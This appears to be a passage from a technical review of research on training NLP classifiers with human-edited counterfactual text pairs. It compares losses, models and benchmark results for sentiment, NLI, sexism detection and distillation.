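*PairCFR* begins with an argument about why cross-entropy favours the edited words. Suppose a positive text has one feature that the editor changes from *x*ᵣ to *c*ᵣ, and another, *x*꜀, that stays the same. Let *w*ᵣ and *w*꜀ be their weights, and let σ be the function that turns a score into a probability. The cross-entropy for the pair is

L_CE = −log σ(*w*ᵣ*x*ᵣ + *w*꜀*x*꜀) − log[1 − σ(*w*ᵣ*c*ᵣ + *w*꜀*x*꜀)]

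To reduce the loss, training has to raise the original's score and lower the revision's. Increasing *w*ᵣ does both because the edited feature has opposite signs in the two texts. Changing *w*꜀ moves both scores in the same direction. If *x*ᵣ = 1, *c*ᵣ = −1, *x*꜀ = 1 and both weights start at zero, *w*ᵣ grows while *w*꜀ stays at zero.

This is correct, but the same cancellation removes "horror", and it also occurs in least-squares regression. The cause is in the data, so replacing cross-entropy may not prevent it.

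The proposed remedy is to add a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For text *i*, it is

L_CL = −avgₚ log [ exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) + Σₙ exp(*s*ᵢₙ/τ)) ]

Here *p* stands for a text in the batch with the same label, *n* for one with a different label, and *s* for the cosine similarity between two representations. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar texts dominate. The total loss is λL_CL + (1 − λ)L_CE. Each original is in the same batch as its revisions, so it is always compared with them.

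*PairCFR* argues that the other texts in the batch differ from text *i* in many ways, not just in the edited words, so separating them requires a wider range of features. In its supporting derivation, every feature of both texts enters the gradient, but a feature can enter the gradient without gaining weight. Suppose text *i* is positive and the batch contains a negative review with the word "tedious". The loss pushes *i* away from that review, and so away from "tedious". But the review's positive revision, which still contains "tedious", is also in the batch and pulls *i* back towards the word. If every text's edited counterpart is in the batch, the two effects roughly cancel, as they did under cross-entropy.

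### The methods side by side

*PairCFR* also provides the most useful comparison, because it tests all three methods on the same human edits, with ten runs per model for sentiment and seven for NLI. It includes equal numbers of ordinary texts, with and without a contrastive loss. One of these contrastive baselines translates texts into another language and back to get paraphrases. Another looks for hard examples among the originals. The table gives average accuracy over four sentiment test sets (Amazon, Yelp, Twitter and SST-2) and five for NLI (the two halves of MNLI and three stress tests):

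| Training | BERT: sentiment | BERT: NLI | RoBERTa: sentiment | RoBERTa: NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts, cross-entropy | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary texts, contrastive (paraphrases) | 85.8 | 52.4 | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary texts, contrastive (hard examples) | 86.4 | 47.3 | 89.5 | 65.4 |
| CAD, cross-entropy | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| CAD, gradient supervision | 86.6 | 54.2 | 88.1 | 65.1 |
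| CAD, ECF | 86.3 | 54.8 | 89.0 | 64.7 |
| CAD, *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

The paper also reports results for two other models, but its T5 results seem to contain copying errors. Three of one baseline's five sentiment scores with T5 are identical, including the standard deviations, to the new method's scores with RoBERTa.

With plain cross-entropy, CAD had little or no advantage over ordinary texts in NLI. The new method beat cross-entropy training on ordinary texts in all four columns, by 2.1 to 3.2 points. On MNLI, BERT scored 61.4 percent with the new method, compared with 58.4 percent with cross-entropy on ordinary pairs. With training sets of equal size, that is a larger gain than plain training on these edits had produced in the earlier studies.

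But this changes both the data and the loss. A fairer test of the edits uses a contrastive loss on ordinary texts too. With RoBERTa, the edited pairs then lead by only 0.4 points for sentiment and 0.9 for NLI, so most of the improvement is available without edits. With BERT, they lead by 1.2 and 3.2 points, which suggests that the edits add more to the weaker model.

An ablation separates the effect of putting twins in the same batch from the effect of the contrastive loss:

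| Batches | Loss | BERT: sentiment | BERT: NLI | RoBERTa: sentiment | RoBERTa: NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Cross-entropy | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Paired | Cross-entropy | 86.6 | 53.5 | 87.8 | 66.0 |
| Shuffled | Both losses | 87.2 | 54.2 | 89.1 | 65.3 |
| Paired | Both losses | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

For sentiment, keeping edited pairs together added at most 0.3 points without the contrastive loss and 0.8 with it. Separating the pairs therefore explains only a small part of the weak results.

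Pairing alone, which puts each original and its edited version in the same batch, raised RoBERTa's NLI average by 2.1 points, but about 80 percent of that rise came from the negation stress test. RoBERTa scored 52.5 percent on that test after training on ordinary pairs and 45.8 percent after training on shuffled CAD, presumably because the editors had so often used "not" to make contradictions. Paired batches raised the score to 54.4 percent, perhaps because seeing both versions at once stops the model from treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. The gain on this test therefore mostly repaired damage that the edits had done. On ordinary MNLI pairs, pairing added only about half a point.

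The reported BERT result also depended on leaving neutral pairs out of the contrastive loss, a choice specific to NLI. With them included, the average was 53.9, barely above the 53.5 for paired batches with cross-entropy alone.

### Similar losses with machine-written edits

Treviso and colleagues used the pairing differently in CREST, where the classifier selects some words and predicts from those alone. An extra loss encourages the classifier to select the words that the editing program replaced in the original and those it inserted in the revision. Compared with adding the same machine edits to the training set, this raised out-of-domain sentiment scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. MNLI scores fell slightly, and accuracy on human-edited SNLI pairs fell from 71.6 to 67.0 percent.

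Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, report larger gains with a loss that compares three texts. It pulls the original towards a copy with some unimportant words blanked out, and pushes the original away from a version that GPT-4o-mini wrote to have the opposite label. RoBERTa-large averaged about 92 percent on four out-of-domain sentiment sets, compared with 89 for plain training on the human edits. But the loss, the edits and the blanked copies all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Training with simple random word changes that kept the label reached about 90 percent. For sexism, *SALAD* found almost no difference on tweets from another source (83.4 against 83.1 percent).

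Some more recent work leaves the pairing out of the loss. *Macro* (2026) only adds machine-written edits to the training set. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains small language models to judge whether a response meets a criterion. It turns each original and its counterfactual into a comparison task, in both orders, so both texts appear in the same input.

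### Can a loss recover what no edit touched?

Other training objectives probably don't get more out of the edited pairs alone. Suppose "tedious" and "horror" occur equally often in negative originals and no editor changes either word. Swapping the two throughout the dataset would leave every count, label and pairing unchanged, so a model with no prior knowledge of English would have no basis for treating them differently, whichever objective it was trained with.

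Pretraining can supply that knowledge. A model like RoBERTa has probably learned that "tedious" is used much like "awful", and a loss that preserves more of this knowledge could help it use words that seem irrelevant because of the edits. This may be why contrastive losses helped RoBERTa even without edits.

The journal version of ECF offers a little direct evidence of recovery in five hand-picked sentences, including the one about "the expected hoops". RoBERTa misclassified all five after plain training on CAD and got all five right with ECF. But a model trained only on original reviews also got all five right and was more confident than the ECF model on each, so in these examples ECF recovered only part of the performance lost by training on CAD.

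Joshi and He's experiment with edit types would be a better test. Their model trained only on insertions did badly on negations, and rerunning it with each of these losses would show whether any of them fixes this. None of these studies reports running this test.

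## Do human edits still help large pretrained language models?

In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, BERT scored half a point higher when trained on edited pairs than on the same number of ordinary pairs, but RoBERTa scored 3.8 points lower. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, so better pretraining seems to have turned a tiny gain into a loss.

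The edited pairs were still useful to the stronger model. Moving from BERT to RoBERTa raised accuracy by 10 points with edited pairs and 14 with ordinary ones. Joshi and He suggest that a better-pretrained model can already learn less common causal features from the few ordinary examples that reveal them, and that edits therefore add less.

### Learning from a few exceptions

This explanation builds on Tu, Lalwani and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which examines why pretrained models rely less on shortcuts. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up of the premise's words is usually entailed by the premise. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs have such a hypothesis without entailment. HANS tests whether models rely on the rule that word overlap means entailment, and a model that always follows this rule gets about half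 the answers right.

The researchers ran a parallel test with pairs of questions from the site Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Two questions with exactly the same words usually do, and only 247 training pairs are exceptions. The PAWS test set contains pairs that break this rule, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs:

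| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

To find the source of the gains on HANS, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment MNLI pairs with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs didn't have this effect. So the models needed a few exceptions in the training data to learn that word overlap is misleading, though pretraining had made them better at learning from these exceptions.

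Pretraining barely helped on PAWS, where the sentences are longer and more complex. Even training directly on about 12,000 PAWS examples raised accuracy slowly, to around 90 percent, while the same number of HANS examples quickly raised it to 100 percent. This suggests that edits could still help a strong model when the exceptions to a shortcut are both rare and hard to learn.

This may not explain Joshi and He's result. If SNLI has as many complete exceptions to the overlap rule as MNLI, a sample of 8,330 ordinary pairs would contain only about 15. Joshi and He's models scored below 10 percent on the HANS pairs that aren't entailments, whether or not they were trained on edited pairs, so they had not learned from those exceptions. RoBERTa may have learned other causal features from rare examples, but nobody has shown which. The explanation also accounts for the lack of a gain better than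 it accounts for the loss of almost 4 points. That loss probably has more to do with the repetitive text and the stronger negation cue in the edited pairs.

### More comparisons of BERT and RoBERTa

Two models on one task are thin evidence for a trend, but several other studies also trained both models with human edits. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when researchers used edits:

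| Study and task | Comparison | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and He, MNLI | Equal size | +0.5 | −3.8 |
| *PairCFR*, NLI | Equal size | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| *PairCFR*, sentiment | Equal size | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| *AutoCAD*, NLI, base models | Edits added | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| *AutoCAD*, NLI, large models | Edits added | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| Thorne and Vlachos, symmetric fact verification | Edits added | +4.4 | +8.7 |

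RoBERTa benefited less than BERT in all three size-matched comparisons, but these use the same edited texts, and two of the three differences between the models are about a point or less. The additive comparisons show no consistent trend. RoBERTa gained twice as much as BERT on fact verification, where the test pairs came from the same project as the training pairs.

Results for sexism and hate speech are also evidence against a general decline in the benefit of human edits. In the 2023 study by Sen and colleagues, training on human edits lowered RoBERTa's scores on posts from the original source but raised them on nearly all test sets from other sources. The researchers also fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large, which has a little under 800 million parameters, and found similar trends with lower scores overall.

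### What is left for RoBERTa-large to gain?

Bae and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters, for every method they compared in *SALAD*. As baselines, they trained it on Kaushik and colleagues' original texts alone and on those texts with the human edits. They did the same with the sexism edits. The comparison is additive, and each figure is an average over three runs:

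| Task | Test set | Originals only | With human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Original reviews | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| | Revised reviews | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| | Yelp | 94.9 | 92.2 |
| | Food reviews | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| | SST-2 | 79.4 | 88.7 |
| | Tweets | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| NLI | Original pairs | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| | Revised pairs | 69.9 | 71.6 |
| | MNLI-hard, matched | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| | MNLI-hard, mismatched | 74.0 | 71.5 |
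| Sexism | Original posts | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| | Revised posts | 49.2 | 91.8 |
| | Tweets | 81.0 | 83.1 |

Without human edits in its training data, RoBERTa-large was already about 95 percent accurate on Yelp and food reviews, and adding them made it slightly worse. The edits raised its accuracy by 8 or 9 points on SST-2 and tweets, where it had started much lower. But random word changes that kept the label helped at least as much on both, so these gains may not have come from flipping labels. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, human edits similarly helped RoBERTa on tweets but not on Yelp.

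In NLI, RoBERTa-large trained without the human edits scored 69.9 percent on the revised pairs, higher than the roughly 67 percent BERT reached with them in Kaushik and colleagues' study. Training on the edits improved BERT's score by about 17 points and RoBERTa-large's by less than 2. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different training settings and perhaps different numbers of revisions. Still, the result is what we would expect if RoBERTa-large had already learned, through better pretraining, much of what a model can learn from the edits.

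The loss of 1.5 to 2.5 points on MNLI-hard is a bigger problem for CAD, especially since the edits made the training set larger. MNLI-hard contains the MNLI pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis got wrong, so cues in the hypothesis should be of little use on these pairs. If edits did poorly on ordinary MNLI only because they removed cues that still work there, they should have improved accuracy on MNLI-hard.

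In sexism detection, RoBERTa-large did no better than guessing on revised posts until it was trained on human edits, so better pretraining hadn't solved the problem. But most of the improvement was on posts from the same editing project, and the gain on tweets from another source was only about 2 points.

Bae and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large without their new loss on edits by GPT-4o-mini (GPT-3.5, according to one table caption). Averaged over the test sets from other sources, the machine edits did slightly better than human ones for sentiment, 89.6 against 88.9 percent, but worse for NLI, 68.8 against 71.6. The NLI comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o-mini only turned entailments into contradictions and vice versa, while people also edited pairs to and from neutral.

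### ChatGPT as a classifier

A large language model can also classify texts without fine-tuning. A user describes the task in a prompt, adds a few labelled examples, and asks for the label of a new text. If this works well enough, nobody needs to train a classifier on edited data.

Sen and colleagues compared the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with RoBERTa models fine-tuned on thousands of posts, with or without edits. ChatGPT often did better than the fine-tuned models and did especially well on HateCheck. But its results varied a lot between datasets, and it did worse than the fine-tuned models on the newest sexism dataset, which came out after ChatGPT's launch.

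The researchers warn that ChatGPT's training data may have included the older test sets and their labels. Its poor result on the newest dataset fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because that dataset's definition of sexism might also have differed more from ChatGPT's than the older datasets' definitions did. RoBERTa is less likely to have this advantage on HateCheck, since its pretraining data predates that test. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that prompting made human edits unnecessary, even for the models of 2023.

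### Human edits as examples in a prompt

Human edits also have a new use as examples in prompts. A prompt may contain only a dozen examples, and if half of them were edits, they would cost about $4 at the 65 cents per revision that Kaushik and colleagues paid. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), including some of the researchers who developed ECF, tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*. They compared human-edited IMDb and SNLI pairs with the same number of ordinary examples.

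The researchers first gave the model four film reviews with their labels and asked it to work out what instruction the labels followed. Some answers were too narrow, such as an instruction to judge reviews of comedies, and others were too vague, such as a request for "an overall evaluation" of the text. The researchers rated 100 answers for each way of choosing the examples, and edited pairs led to clearly better instructions than ordinary reviews did.

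They then tested the model's accuracy with 4, 8 and 12 examples in the prompt, using 500 texts from each test set. The table averages their results over the three prompt sizes. "Similar" means that a program chose examples close in meaning to the text being classified:

| Examples in the prompt | IMDb | Yelp and Amazon | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary texts | 94.9 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 71.9 |
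| Similar ordinary texts, chosen within each label | 96.0 | 89.0 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Random edited pairs | 94.7 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Similar edited pairs | 95.4 | 91.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |

For sentiment, randomly chosen edited pairs beat randomly chosen ordinary reviews by 3.3 points on Yelp and Amazon and made almost no difference on IMDb. CAD had a similar effect on BERT in the first study. The results by prompt size also suggest that the model can pick up misleading cues from a prompt. As the number of ordinary film reviews in the prompt rose from 4 to 12, accuracy rose on IMDb but fell by 2.2 points on Yelp and 1.4 on Amazon. With edited pairs, accuracy rose slightly on both Yelp and Amazon.

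The NLI advantage over random pairs was 2 points, but most of it may not come from editing. An edited pair always contains two different labels, while a few examples picked at random may mostly share one label. Ordinary examples chosen within each label did nearly as well on MNLI as random edited pairs. The differences are also small for tests of 500 texts, where one point equals five answers.

Fan and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy with no examples in the prompt. For sentiment, ordinary film reviews seemed to lower accuracy somewhat outside their own domain, so without that baseline we can't tell whether the edited pairs improved accuracy or just avoided lowering it.

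This is the closest thing to a direct test of human edits on a large language model. However, gpt-3.5-turbo is now several generations old, and a newer model might identify the task as sentiment classification without any examples.

### Edits for training smaller models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns both the correct labels and the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each label. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced half of a small training set with edited versions of the other half. A language model wrote the edits, and each had to change the teacher's prediction, whether or not the teacher was right.

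Their argument for using edits comes from logistic regression, where the information an example gives about the teacher's weights is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and *p* is the probability the teacher gives to one of two labels. This product is 0.25 when the teacher is undecided and about 0.05 when it is 95 percent sure, so an undecided case gives about five times as much information. An edit that only just flips the teacher's prediction leaves it nearly undecided, so it should be a very useful example.

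This argument may not apply to most human edits. Kaushik and colleagues' editors had to make the new label clearly correct, and a good teacher model would probably classify both versions of a review with high confidence. Even Hamman and colleagues' example, in which "I loved the movie" becomes "I hated the movie", doesn't seem likely to produce an uncertain prediction.

The method did help in their experiments, which used DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 models and 8 to 512 training examples. With 8 IMDb examples, it improved one distillation method by more than 10 points. The gains were largest with 64 examples or fewer, which resembles Joshi and He's finding that edits help most when data is scarce.

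Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, extend the idea to answering questions about a passage. GPT-4o-mini changes the passage so that the same question has a different answer, for instance by replacing one date with another. The researchers then check each edit with a score:

CFD = [*L*(*A*′ | *Q*, *C*′) / *L*(*A*′ | *Q*)] / (*AA* + δ)

*Q* is the question, *C*′ the edited passage and *A*′ the new answer. *L* is the teacher's loss, which is high when the teacher assigns the answer a low probability, and *AA* measures how closely the teacher's answer matches *A*′. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. A low score means the teacher gives the new answer and the edited passage makes this answer much more likely. The method keeps only edits with low scores.

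They used T5-Large (770 million parameters) to teach T5-Base (220 million), and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to teach one with 1.5 billion. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how many words the student's answer shares with the correct one. They are averages over training sets of 16 to 256 examples, with the same total number of examples on both sides:

| Student | Test questions | Unedited examples | Half edited |
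|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Same source | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| T5-Base | Other sources | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same source | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Other sources | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The gains on the three test sets from other sources are about a point or less. With only 16 examples, Qwen did slightly worse with edits on all three.

The baseline was also weak. For the unedited training set, the researchers chose the examples on which the teacher was least certain, although they had found that students learn poorly from such examples. The edited set contained only half as many of these. Comparing the edited set with a random sample of unedited examples would better show what the edits add.

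Neither distillation study used human edits, so they provide little evidence on whether people would write better edits. Kehelella and Dutta note that few researchers have used counterfactual data to fine-tune large language models.

### Fine-tuning a large model on human edits

No one appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning a current large language model on human-edited pairs improves its results outside the original domain. But there is evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary NLI pairs causes the kind of problem that the edits were meant to solve.

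Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on all of SNLI. They tested every model on NLI data from other sources, divided into harder and easier datasets:

| Model | SNLI training | SNLI | Harder datasets | Easier datasets |
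|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | All | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | All | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 pairs | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points but lowered it on the harder datasets, by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. A dataset counted as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent on it. This rule could exaggerate GPT-4o-mini's drop, but it doesn't explain Gemini's larger one, because Gemini's scores weren't used to classify the datasets.

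The large models' lead over RoBERTa and DeBERTa is also uneven. Three of the six harder test sets come from ANLI, whose writers set out to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. On the easier datasets, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini matched DeBERTa-large after training on less than 2 percent as many pairs.

Stacey and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by replacing up to 15 percent of the training pairs. In one version, they chose pairs that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, which is close to adding exceptions to the usual patterns, as Tu and colleagues' findings suggest doing. This didn't help on average, perhaps because some of those pairs had wrong labels. Choosing more complex pairs improved results on the harder datasets. Pairs written by a language model helped more on the easier datasets, and making those pairs more complex improved results on both kinds of dataset.

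They didn't test human-edited pairs, but their set-up would suit such a test. Kaushik and colleagues' NLI training set contains 8,330 pairs, which would fit within the budget of 10,000. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on those pairs and another on 8,330 ordinary pairs, then compare both with the original model. Including the original model matters because edits might undo only part of the harm that fine-tuning causes, in which case prompting the original model would still be better.

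There seem to be no published scores for current large models on the revised IMDb reviews, the revised SNLI pairs or the contrast sets. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier on human-edited texts in 2026, but it was multilingual BERT. Adding machine-written edits to its training data generally raised its accuracy on human-edited sentences in topic classification.

High scores from a current model on the older datasets would be hard to interpret. The revised reviews and sentence pairs have been public since about 2019, and the model may have been trained on them and their labels, as Sen and colleagues suspected of ChatGPT. A convincing test would need people to edit new texts and keep the edited versions private until the models had been tested.
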